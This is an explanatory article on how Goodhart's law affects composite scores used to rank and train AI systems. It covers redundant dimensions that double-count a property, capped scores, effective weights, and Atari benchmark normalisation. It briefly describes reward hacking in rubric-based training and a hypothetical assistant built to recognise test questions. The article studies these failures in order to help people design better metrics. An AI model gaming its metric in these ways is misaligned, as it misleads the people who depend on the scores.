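# Goodhart's law in composite metrics for AI systems: redundant dimensions and capped scores

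## What a composite metric is and what Goodhart's law says about it

A composite metric is one number computed from several scores. International bodies use such numbers to rank countries, and AI developers use them to rank and train their systems. For example, a language model's grade may combine its accuracy, safety and speed. A single grade makes it easy for buyers to compare AI assistants, but the developers can see it too and try to raise it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked quality well while people only observed it tends to track quality less well once people work to raise it. Two mistakes in building the composite can make this worse. One is to include two scores that measure the same property, so the total counts that property twice. The other is to cap a score, so improvement beyond the cap does not raise the total.

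### From several scores to one

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, lays out ten steps that run from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. The arithmetic itself needs four. The designer chooses the dimensions, meaning the scores that will enter the composite. These come in different units (a percentage of correct answers, a number of seconds), so the designer rescales each one to a common range such as 0 to 100. Each dimension then gets a weight, which states how much it should count. Last, the designer combines the weighted scores, most simply by adding them up:

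$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k f_k(x_k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $S$ is the composite. For each dimension $k$, $x_k$ is the system's raw measurement, $f_k$ is the function that rescales it, and $w_k$ is the dimension's weight. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, $S$ stays on the same 0 to 100 scale as its parts. The $w_k$ are nominal weights, the ones written into the formula. A dimension's effective weight is how much of the variation in $S$ it accounts for, which can be quite different from its nominal weight.

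The rescaling function determines how much an improvement adds to the score. A common choice is the min-max rule, $f(x) = 100\,(x - x_{\min})/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$, which is linear, so every extra unit adds the same amount. Other functions add less for each further increase. For example, the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking that the OECD handbook uses as its running example, uses logarithms for telephones and electricity. A function can also be flat above some level, which makes it a cap.

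Adding up the scores is also a choice. It allows compensation, where a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. The handbook warns that a composite may therefore hide serious failings in some dimensions from readers who see only the total. It also describes an ongoing dispute over whether to combine indicators at all. Those it calls aggregators think a single figure captures something real and gets attention, while non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. The handbook leaves the dispute open and acknowledges that building a composite depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules.

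### A help-desk assistant

An invented example will make the formula concrete. A company wants an AI assistant for its help desk and scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on accuracy ($A$), thoroughness ($T$), detail ($D$) and speed ($V$). Each carries a weight of one quarter:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{4}A + \tfrac{1}{4}T + \tfrac{1}{4}D + \tfrac{1}{4}V$$

Accuracy is the percentage of test questions that the assistant answers correctly. Thoroughness and detail sound like different virtues, and the company presumably meant them to be. In practice its graders give both marks by the look of the answer, so that $T$ and $D$ both equal $L$, a score that rises with the answer's length. Speed depends on the response time of $t$ seconds:

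$$V = \min(100,\ 200/t)$$

An assistant that takes ten seconds gets 20 points for speed, one that takes four seconds gets 50, and one that takes two seconds gets 100. At one second, $200/t$ would be 200, but the minimum caps the score at 100. A candidate with $A = 80$, $L = 60$ and a response time of four seconds scores $(80 + 60 + 60 + 50)/4 = 62.5$.

The company wants customers to leave with their problem solved and without a long wait. That is the target, and $S$ is the proxy the company can measure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy for what its users want, and they give a medical example of how much the two can differ. Researchers looked for the factors in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and the list included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed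 who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends on who goes to the doctor, so their model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, met the problem in monetary policy. As Thomas and Uminsky tell it, central banks in several countries tried in the early 1970s to control inflation by targeting quantities that had kept a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, drew the general lesson that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it to control the outcome. (Britain's own new system dated from 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper, calls the experience of running it "troublesome and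 at times unhappy".)

The version most people know came later, in 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea came from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

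Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the goal $G$ and the metric that stands in for it $M$. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between the two. They distinguish four ways this can happen and note that several often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the metric is the goal plus a random error, so a system with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a lucky error. Suppose the company tests ten assistants whose true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the composite adds a random error of the same size (perhaps the sample of questions happened to suit one of them). If both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer will on average score about 11 points above the mean, and half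 of that lead is luck. With 1,000 candidates, the lead grows to about 23 points, half of it still luck. The winner's score then overstates its quality by about 11 points instead of 5, but the company still gets a better assistant from the larger field. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of inexact metric avoids this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, rates it the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores. This corrects the estimates but doesn't change which assistant comes first if the test is equally noisy for all of them.

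El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a noisy measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it harms the goal. Long tails make the strong form more likely. The normally distributed errors in the calculation above are milder, since the goal there keeps rising with the score.

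*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those used to check the metric. Suppose the company looked at answers of 50 to 300 words and correctly found that the longer ones served customers better. Optimising hard for $S$ then produces an assistant that writes 3,000-word answers, which no customer finishes. Sometimes the designer has fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line to the early part of a curve. In other cases, the relationship itself changes past some boundary, or the measuring instrument becomes inaccurate. Manheim and Garrabrant mention gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits.

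*Causal* Goodhart can occur without extreme values. Good answers may tend to be long because an assistant's knowledge increases both length and quality. If a developer instructs the assistant to add 100 words to every reply, $L$ rises but the assistant knows no more than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimized against a learned judge, gives almost the same example, with informativeness as the common cause, but uses the label somewhat more loosely. In its version, the judge has learned to score long answers higher and so selects them, though they are no better than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal" for cases in which somebody intervenes, and would classify selection on a misunderstood correlation as regressional or extremal. In both cases the score rises while the target stays the same, which matters more to the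 designer of a composite than the label does.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. A vendor that knows the company's formula could build an assistant that recognises the test questions and answers those with care, while ordinary customers get something cheaper. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances, and others put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients waiting less than four hours, compared with 69% in a patient survey. An AI system can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a model that actively manipulates its proxy. The models in its 2022 experiments were too weak for that, and the paper advises caution about extending its results to stronger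 ones.

### Choosing a system and training one

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard someone selects or trains a system to raise the metric. The company that picks one of ten finished assistants applies rather little pressure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it sets a threshold $c$ and admits only systems with $M \geq c$. Selection doesn't change the assistants, so even if the company has built $S$ badly, the worst it can do is buy the wrong one of the ten. Their makers presumably built all ten for real customers, so even the wrong one should be usable.

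A composite $S$ that is tolerable for choosing which assistant to buy can be dangerous for training one. In training, the developer uses $S$ as the reward, and each update shifts the assistant towards whatever raised the score, including behaviour that no assistant on the market had shown before. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning consists of finding parameters $\theta$ that reduce a cost function $J(\theta)$, so a measure is the target by definition. A flaw in the formula that would at most swap two close candidates in a ranking now pushes the assistant in the same direction at every step.

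Public leaderboards fall somewhere in between. Each ranking only compares finished systems, but developers use it to build the next system, so the pressure to optimize for the metric accumulates over the years. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by a composite that multiplies the answer's precision and recall by those of the supporting sentences. Schuff and colleagues took ten real submissions, added five artificial ones to cover extremes such as correct answers with random supporting sentences, and had crowdworkers judge the results. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the human ratings and became less informative the more the field used them, which is the pattern Goodhart's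 law predicts. Schuff and colleagues call their evidence initial, and it covers only ten real systems on one leaderboard.

### Why people add dimensions, and what they assume

The usual advice for preventing the gaming of a metric is to use more metrics. Thomas and Uminsky recommend this, and quote the management writer Andrew Likierman, who says it is much harder to game several at once. His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against reducing the metrics to a single score, which is what a composite does.

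There is still a decent case for adding dimensions within one score. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) observes that a metric gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, science and art have no weight, and even a crude measure of them will help. Manheim also argues that different metrics usually call for different behaviour, so someone who games one tends to lose on another. Adding dimensions can also reduce noise, because the average of $n$ measurements with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and less noise weakens the regressional effect.

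All of these arguments hold only if the dimensions are distinct. If two measurements share the same error, averaging them removes none of it. And if the same trick raises both, the second gives no protection against it. Manheim himself points out that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to prevent failure if the pupils cheat on tests. In the help-desk score, $T$ and $D$ both measure $L$, so a padded answer raises both, and listing them separately gives the company no extra safeguard.

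The advice also works only if each dimension's score can change. Speed ought to limit length, because a longer answer usually takes longer to produce and so loses points on $V$. That works for an assistant that needs five seconds. For one that needs one second, $V$ stays at 100 until the response time passes two seconds, so extra words don't lower it before then. Manheim recommends limits of this kind in some settings, since a standard to meet creates less pressure than a quantity to maximise, though he warns that people may grow complacent once they reach it. In a composite, however, the pressure shifts to the other dimensions, and an assistant that already answers within two seconds can raise its score only by getting more questions right or writing more.

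## How redundant dimensions count one property twice

A point of length raises the help-desk score twice as much as a point of accuracy. Take an assistant that answers in one second and scores 80 for accuracy, 60 for length and the full 100 for speed. Its composite is $(80 + 60 + 60 + 100)/4 = 75$. Its developer then makes a change that lowers accuracy by 15 points and raises length by 10, while the response time stays under two seconds. The composite rises to $(65 + 70 + 70 + 100)/4 = 76.25$, even though the assistant now gets 15 more questions in every hundred wrong.

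Suppose the company notices that $T$ and $D$ are the same number, replaces both with a single $L$, and gives each of the three remaining dimensions a weight of one third. The same change to the assistant now lowers the composite by 1.67, from $(80 + 60 + 100)/3 = 80$ to $(65 + 70 + 100)/3 = 78.33$. Under the original formula, a developer could give up almost two points of accuracy for every point gained on length and still raise the composite. After the merger, losing one point of accuracy cancels out a one-point gain on length.

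The merger helps only because it reduces the weight on length. If the company had merged $T$ and $D$ but kept their combined weight of one half, the change would still gain 1.25 points. The merger removes double-counting, which is the extra weight, beyond what the designer intended, that a property gets because several dimensions reward it. But it doesn't make length a good measure of anything. A change that loses 8 points of accuracy and gains 10 of length still raises the merged score by 0.67.

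### Where redundancy comes from

Dimensions are redundant when they measure the same property, wholly or in part. Scores on redundant dimensions correlate, but two dimensions can correlate for at least three reasons, and only some of these justify merging the dimensions.

The simplest reason two dimensions count one property twice is that their definitions overlap, as with thoroughness and detail. This happens easily in a rubric, a list of written criteria against which a judge (usually a language model) checks each answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking whether separate criteria provide different information or just reward the same property again, and whether removing a criterion would change anything except the allocation of points. It also cautions against calling criteria redundant just because they tend to be met together.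 A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, for example, but those two criteria check different things. In an example of real overlap from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks loses to a less informative one whose recommendation happens to satisfy three overlapping criteria.

Two distinct properties can also have a common cause. Suppose the company scores accuracy on billing questions and accuracy on technical questions separately. An assistant built on a more capable model will probably do better on both, so the two scores might correlate at 0.9 across ten candidates. They are still different properties, because a developer could improve only billing accuracy by giving the assistant billing manuals, which would not help a customer whose router has failed.

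Finally, the judge can produce the correlation. Under the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences every separate mark. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies of the effect in human raters from as early as 1920, and gives it as a reason for judging criteria one at a time. Language models also often conflate distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of their use as judges. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall verdict along with separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and the style scores correlated perfectly with the overall ones.

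It is hard to tell halo from a common cause, because good work tends to be good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of a Brazilian school examination. Each judge's marks for the five competencies correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79 on average, but much of that is because strong writers do well on all five. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that accounts for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, and the correlations that remained averaged 0.26. When six of the cheaper judges marked each competency in a separate call, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with five of the six showing a drop. The study is a single-author preprint, and Sunkavalli added the separate-call test after registering the study's plan. It also found no credible evidence that language models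 show more halo than trained human markers do.

The right response depends on why the dimensions correlate. Merging makes sense for thoroughness and detail, but merging billing and technical accuracy would lose information. A halo effect comes from the scoring itself, so scoring each dimension in a separate call seems a more direct fix than changing the weights.

### Effective weight

A designer can calculate how much each dimension counts in practice. From here on, let $x_k$ stand for a score after rescaling, so that $S = \sum_k w_k x_k$. The effective weight of dimension $k$ is

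$$e_k = \frac{w_k \,\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(S)$ measures how widely the composite varies across systems, and $\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, S)$ measures how much dimension $k$ varies with it. The numerators add up to $\mathrm{Cov}(S, S)$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(S)$, so the effective weights always sum to 1. The definition comes from Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on psychological testing.

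Consider three dimensions, each with a nominal weight of one third and a variance of 1. The first two correlate at 0.9, and the third is independent of both. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 2(0.9)}{9} = \frac{4.8}{9}$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, S) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, S) = \frac{1 + 0.9}{3} = \frac{1.9}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_3, S) = \frac{1}{3}$$

$$e_1 = e_2 = \frac{1.9}{4.8} = 39.6\%, \qquad e_3 = \frac{1}{4.8} = 20.8\%$$

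The pair holds 79% of the effective weight, although the formula assigns it 67%. A correlation well below 0.9 also inflates the pair's share. For a correlation of $\rho$, the share is $(2 + 2\rho)/(3 + 2\rho)$, which is 75% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 80% when the two dimensions are identical.

If the pair measures one property, 67% was probably too much to begin with. A designer who wanted that property to count as much as the third dimension could give each dimension in the pair a quarter of the weight and the third dimension half. The pair's effective weight is then 49%.

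Unequal variances, as well as correlation, can make effective weights differ from nominal ones. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. The dean can correct this by rescaling all three to the same variance, but rescaling doesn't remove correlation. If teaching and administrative work correlate at 0.7, each is nearly three times as important as publications, as measured by the squared correlation with the total.

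An effective weight can even be negative. Suppose that all the candidate help-desk assistants are equally accurate and take more than two seconds, so the cap on speed has no effect. Longer answers take longer, so assume that length and speed have a correlation of $-0.8$ and equal variances. With both $T$ and $D$ in the formula, the effective weights are 133% for length and $-33\%$ for speed. Faster assistants tend to rank lower, even though the company gave speed a positive weight. If a single $L$ replaces $T$ and $D$, length and speed each have an effective weight of 50%.

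Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights because these can be negative and so cannot be read as shares. They prefer the main effect, the average fraction by which the composite's variance would fall if a dimension were held fixed. It is never negative, and it works for curved relationships. But main effects need not sum to 1 when the dimensions correlate, so they have to be rescaled before they can be compared with nominal weights.

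### What happened in published indices

People who build country and university rankings have long known about double-counting. The OECD handbook explains that if two indicators are collinear (one is a linear function of the other) and carry weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the property they both measure has a weight of $w_1 + w_2$. It also notes that when a designer sorts indicators into groups and weights every indicator equally, the group with the most indicators counts the most. An AI developer who tests five aspects of coding and one of safety, then averages the six scores, has unintentionally given coding five times the weight of safety.

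Paruolo and colleagues measured the gap between indicators' weights and their importance in six well-known indices. One of these, the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, gave a weight of 20% to the ratio of teachers to students, its main indicator of teaching. After rescaling the main effects to sum to 1, they found that this ratio had an importance of 9%. Two opinion surveys, one of academics and one of employers, had a combined nominal weight of 50%, but their main effects came to about 61% on the same scale. Differences in spread, as well as correlation, may explain part of this. In either case, a reader who relied on the published weights would have thought teaching mattered about twice as much as it did.

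In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, the nominal weights ranged from 11% for enrolment in education to 33% each for life expectancy and income. The index's four indicators all correlated with each other at 0.70 or more. Their main effects were similar, between 0.78 and 0.84, so enrolment was about as important as income despite having a third of the weight.

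One might expect the designers to fix such gaps by adjusting the nominal weights until the measured importance comes out as declared. Paruolo and colleagues worked out what weights this would take for the five indices that add up their scores. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, meaning that a country or university would lose points for doing better. So a designer who has chosen strongly correlated dimensions often can't repair the result through weights alone. (If the designer cares only about exchange rates, such as how many points of income should offset a point of life expectancy, then the nominal weights already give those and there is nothing to repair.)

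### Ranking and training

Exchange rates and shares of variation come apart most clearly when a developer starts to train on the composite.

In a one-off ranking, double counting distorts the order less when the indicators are strongly correlated. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index rank countries in roughly the same order, so the choice of weights makes little difference, and Paruolo and colleagues call those weights "little more than cosmetic". Likewise, if the more long-winded of ten help-desk assistants are also the more accurate, counting length twice leaves their order mostly intact.

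Training removes this protection, because an optimiser can break the correlation by padding the answers, as in causal Goodhart. The result then depends on how much a point of each property adds to $S$ and how hard that point is to get. As a simplification, suppose that each round of training shifts every property in proportion to how much a point of it adds to $S$. If length and accuracy were equally easy to change, length would move twice as far as accuracy in every round under the original formula, and equally far after the merger, but length is presumably much easier to change.

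*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In the rubrics it analysed, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Training raised scores on these criteria, while the answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational and concerns criteria that reward inclusion, whether or not they overlap, so it supports the help-desk example only loosely.

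Redundancy can also weaken a safeguard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria during training, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. If $r$ criteria repeat one requirement and each drops out independently with probability $f$, the requirement disappears only when all of them drop out, which has probability $f^r$. With three copies and $f = 0.5$, this happens 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single criterion. The proposed fix is to group similar criteria and drop each group as a block.

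### Should correlated dimensions get less weight?

The argument for reducing the weight of correlated dimensions runs as follows:

1. The designer intends each property to have a certain weight.
2. In a weighted sum, a property's weight is the total weight of all the dimensions that measure it.
3. Dimensions that correlate strongly measure the same property.
4. So strongly correlated dimensions give their property more weight than the designer intended, and the designer should reduce it.

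Premise 2 is arithmetic. Premise 1 is mostly reasonable, though it assumes the designer thought about properties when choosing the weights and didn't just divide 100% by the number of items on a list. Premise 3 is the weak point. The OECD handbook mentions an index of how ready countries are for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. The handbook doesn't settle whether these are one property or two aspects of adopting technology that each deserve full weight. Because measures of the same broad thing nearly always correlate somewhat, it suggests a threshold above which correlation counts as a symptom of double-counting. But it warns that adjusting weights based on apparent redundancy could be dangerous, and says designers should also examine what each indicator means and how it relates to the phenomenon being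 measured.

If a composite score gives equal weight to billing accuracy, technical accuracy and speed, a developer who lets billing accuracy slip by 10 points needs 10 more points of speed to make up for it. If the company sees the correlation of 0.9 between the two accuracy scores and halves their weights relative to speed, 5 points are enough. Treating two distinct properties as one has made it easier to neglect customers with billing questions. Methods that derive weights automatically from the correlations, such as inverse-covariance weighting, carry the same risk because they build premise 3 into the calculation.

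So the argument needs a narrower third premise, that the dimensions measure the same property either by definition or because nobody could change one without changing the other. With that premise, the argument covers thoroughness and detail as the company's graders mark them, but it still faces two objections.

#### Repeated measurement reduces noise

Psychometricians deliberately measure one thing many times, because twenty arithmetic questions give a steadier estimate of a pupil's skill than one does. This is *reflective* measurement, in which the scores are all effects of one underlying property. The scores should therefore correlate, and dropping one loses little except precision. In *formative* measurement, the dimensions together make up what the designer cares about, as accuracy and speed make up good service. Dropping a dimension changes what the total means, and the dimensions don't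 have to correlate. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic covered in the OECD handbook, measures how well a set of indicators describes a single construct. A high value is desirable in an arithmetic test, but in an index meant to combine several different things it may be a sign of double-counting.

Most composites for AI systems should probably include both repeated measurements of the same property and measurements of different properties. The designer can average the repeated measurements into one score, which reduces noise, and then weight that score once against the others. Reducing noise this way doesn't require giving a property more weight when it has more measurements.

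A stronger version of the objection is that a more precise measurement does deserve somewhat more weight. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent properties, each with a variance of 1, and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 1. If the company measures each property once, the best linear estimate of the target gives each score a weight of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If it measures the first property twice, the noise in the average has a variance of 0.5, and the best weight for that average is $1/(1+0.5) = 0.67$. The second measurement therefore justifies giving the first property a third more weight, but adding it to the composite as another dimension would double that property's weight. Doubling would be about right only if the measurements were almost entirely noise.

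Even that much assumes independent errors. If $n$ measurements have errors that correlate at $\varphi$ on average, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could take the figure past about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. These were votes by different judges on one question, whereas a composite has scores on different dimensions, but correlated errors limit averaging in the same way. Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't help much either: Sunkavalli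 found that it made the essay marks more consistent without bringing them up to human accuracy. In the help-desk score, $T$ and $D$ are the same number, so $\varphi = 1$ and the second mark adds no information at all.

#### Agreement may show that a property matters

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write grading criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. They delete criteria with identical wording, because exact duplicates could distort the score, but keep criteria that are only similar. They reason that if an expert and an educator both ask for something, it may be important, and merging the two requests would reduce its influence. When they had a language model merge overlapping criteria, the judges' accuracy fell by at least five points on both benchmarks they tried. However, that step also removed conflicting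 criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

This is a problem for the argument, because a repeated criterion can be closer to the right weight than a single one. The agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the roles are, but one model plays all five and may repeat itself out of habit, much as Kohli's judges make the same mistakes. If the agreement is good evidence, the designer can list the criterion once with a higher weight, which others can see and argue about. Counting repeated mentions seems a defensible rough estimate of that weight when there is nothing better to go on, but the help-desk company can ask whoever wrote its criteria. It may have listed both thoroughness and detail because it cares a great deal about complete answers, but it's more likely that somebody wrote down two words for the same thing.

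## How a capped score changes what is rewarded

Double-counting rewards length more than the help-desk company intended. The cap on speed has the opposite fault, because an assistant that already answers within two seconds gets no higher score for answering faster.

A hard cap is the function

$$f(x) = \min(x, c)$$

where $c$ is the ceiling. Below $c$, every extra unit of $x$ adds the same amount to the score, and above $c$ it adds nothing. In the help-desk score, $x = 200/t$ and $c = 100$. Some caps exist without anyone choosing them. A test with 100 questions has a ceiling at 100 correct answers, so a benchmark that most models have nearly solved affects a composite in the same way.

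Other rules look similar but reward different things. A *pass mark* gives full points at or above $c$ and none below it. A *smooth curve*, such as $100(1 - e^{-x/100})$, gives fewer points for each further improvement but always gives some. The table shows the points for speed under each rule.

| Response time | $200/t$ | Hard cap at 100 | Pass mark at 100 | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22 |
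| 4 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 1 second | 200 | 100 | 100 | 86 |

A *gate* acts on the whole composite. If the company rejects any assistant that takes longer than four seconds, it multiplies $S$ by 1 when $t \leq 4$ and by 0 otherwise. An assistant can make up for a poor speed score by being more accurate, but if it takes longer than four seconds, its composite is 0 however accurate it is.

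### What the cap does to the help-desk score

Cutting an assistant's response time from four seconds to two raises $V$ from 50 to 100. Speed has a weight of one quarter, so the composite rises by 12.5 points. Cutting it from two seconds to one adds nothing. In general, each extra point on dimension $k$ adds $w_k$ to $S$ below the ceiling and 0 above it, so a developer who trains on $S$ has no reason to make the assistant respond in less than two seconds. That may be fine if customers can't tell one second from two.

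A system above the ceiling can also give up $x_k - c$ without losing any points, so its developer can trade that slack for something that does earn points. Suppose an assistant answers in one second, and its developer lets it write longer answers until it takes two. Length rises by 10 points, and the composite by $(10 + 10)/4 = 5$. Without the cap, the speed score would have fallen from 200 to 100, taking 25 points off the composite, for a net drop of 20. The cap therefore removes the reward for being faster than two seconds and also makes slowing down raise the composite, as long as the extra time goes into something that the formula rewards.

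The cap also produces ties, an effect called saturation. Once every candidate answers within two seconds, each gets the same 25 points for speed, so speed can't affect their order. The covariance of $V$ with $S$ is then zero, and so is the effective weight of speed, although its weight in the published formula is still 25%.

### How the two flaws compound

When all the rivals are at the cap, the help-desk formula reduces to

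$$S = \tfrac{1}{4}A + \tfrac{1}{2}L + 25$$

Length now has two thirds of the nominal weight that still matters, and accuracy has one third. If the two are uncorrelated and equally spread out, their effective weights are proportional to the squares of their nominal weights, which gives length 80% and accuracy 20%. Length would have half the nominal weight that still matters if only one of the flaws were present, and one third, as the company presumably wanted, if neither were.

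The cap doesn't change the exchange rate between length and accuracy. The more important interaction is with speed, which ought to discourage padding. Suppose that adding 10 points of length always takes one more second. Under the original formula, the extra length adds 5 points, so the total score rises whenever the speed score $V$ falls by less than 20. The total rises for an assistant that takes four seconds, because $V$ drops from 50 to 40, but falls for one that takes two seconds, because $V$ drops from 100 to 67. The break-even times are as follows.

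| Formula | Which assistants gain by padding |
|---|---|
| $T$ and $D$ separate, speed capped | Those under 1.5 seconds or over 2.7 |
| $T$ and $D$ separate, no cap | Those over 2.7 seconds |
| Single $L$, speed capped | Those under 1.2 seconds or over 4 |
| Single $L$, no cap | Those over 4 seconds |

The cap gives the fastest assistants a reason to pad, and double-counting extends that reason to more of them. Merging $T$ and $D$ shrinks the problem at the fast end but doesn't remove it. (The slow assistants pad for a different reason: $200/t$ flattens out as $t$ grows, so a further second costs them little.)

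### Why anyone would cap a score: Atari

The best case for caps comes from video games. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, long tested their agents on 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. The raw scores are hard to combine. As Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out, Pong scores run from −21 to 21 while Chopper Command goes up to 999,900, so a plain average would mostly measure Chopper Command. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

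$$\mathrm{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

An agent gets 0 if it plays no better than random button-pressing and 1 if it matches a human reference score.

This puts the games on one scale, but an average of HNS still allows a lot of compensation. Take an agent that scores $(10, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ on four games and another that scores $(1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9)$. The specialist has a mean of 2.875 and the all-rounder 1.05, though the specialist plays three of the four games at half the human level. The capped human-normalised score is

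$$\mathrm{CHNS} = \max(\min(\mathrm{HNS},\,1),\,0)$$

With this cap on each game, the specialist's mean falls to 0.625 and the all-rounder's only to 0.975.

The same reversal happened with real agents. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) introduced the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games and compared it with earlier agents, also from DeepMind. Three of the six agents in their comparison show the reversal.

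| | MuZero | R2D2 (bandit) | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HNS | 5,662% | 5,462% | 4,766% |
| Mean capped HNS | 89.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Games above human level | 51 | 54 | 57 |
| 5th percentile of HNS | 0.03% | 93% | 117% |

MuZero had the highest plain mean of the six and the lowest capped mean. It did extremely well on some games but no better than random on others, such as Venture. Raising it to human level on Venture would have increased its plain mean by $100/57 = 1.75$ percentage points, from about 5,662% to 5,664%. Its capped mean would have risen by the same amount, but the change from 89.9% to about 91.7% would have been more noticeable.

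The choice of metric therefore affects which problems look worth solving. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. Anyone trying to raise the plain mean would have had little reason to keep training for Skiing. When it announced Agent57, DeepMind (2020) used scores on the bottom 5% of games to show that agents from 2019 were still struggling with the same games as agents from 2012. Such a percentile also draws attention to an agent's weakest games, without capping any scores.

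#### What the cap hides

An agent that scores 1 on every game and an agent that scores 10 on every game both get 100%. Agent57 reached 100%, so no later agent could beat it on this measure. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that agents could still improve on Atari, since MuZero had shown that much higher average scores were possible.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 after 90 billion frames with a newer agent, MEME, after 1 billion. On Asteroids, MEME scored about 364,000 and Agent57 about 105,000. On Beam Rider, Agent57 led by 284,000 to 52,000. All four scores are above the human reference, so the capped score is 1 in each case and both differences disappear.

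The level of the ceiling is also disputed. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued that the usual human reference is too low and proposed human world records instead. If it is too low, beating it is weak evidence of superhuman play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the reference may understate what people can do, but still thought it a reasonable standard of competence.

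A cap is still needed when the reference score is higher. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, presented an agent that beat 22 human world records. When Fan normalised the agent's scores by the world records, the mean was 154%, so an agent can average well above the record level while beating fewer than half of the records. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde capped their own measure at 2, which is twice the distance from random play to the world record.

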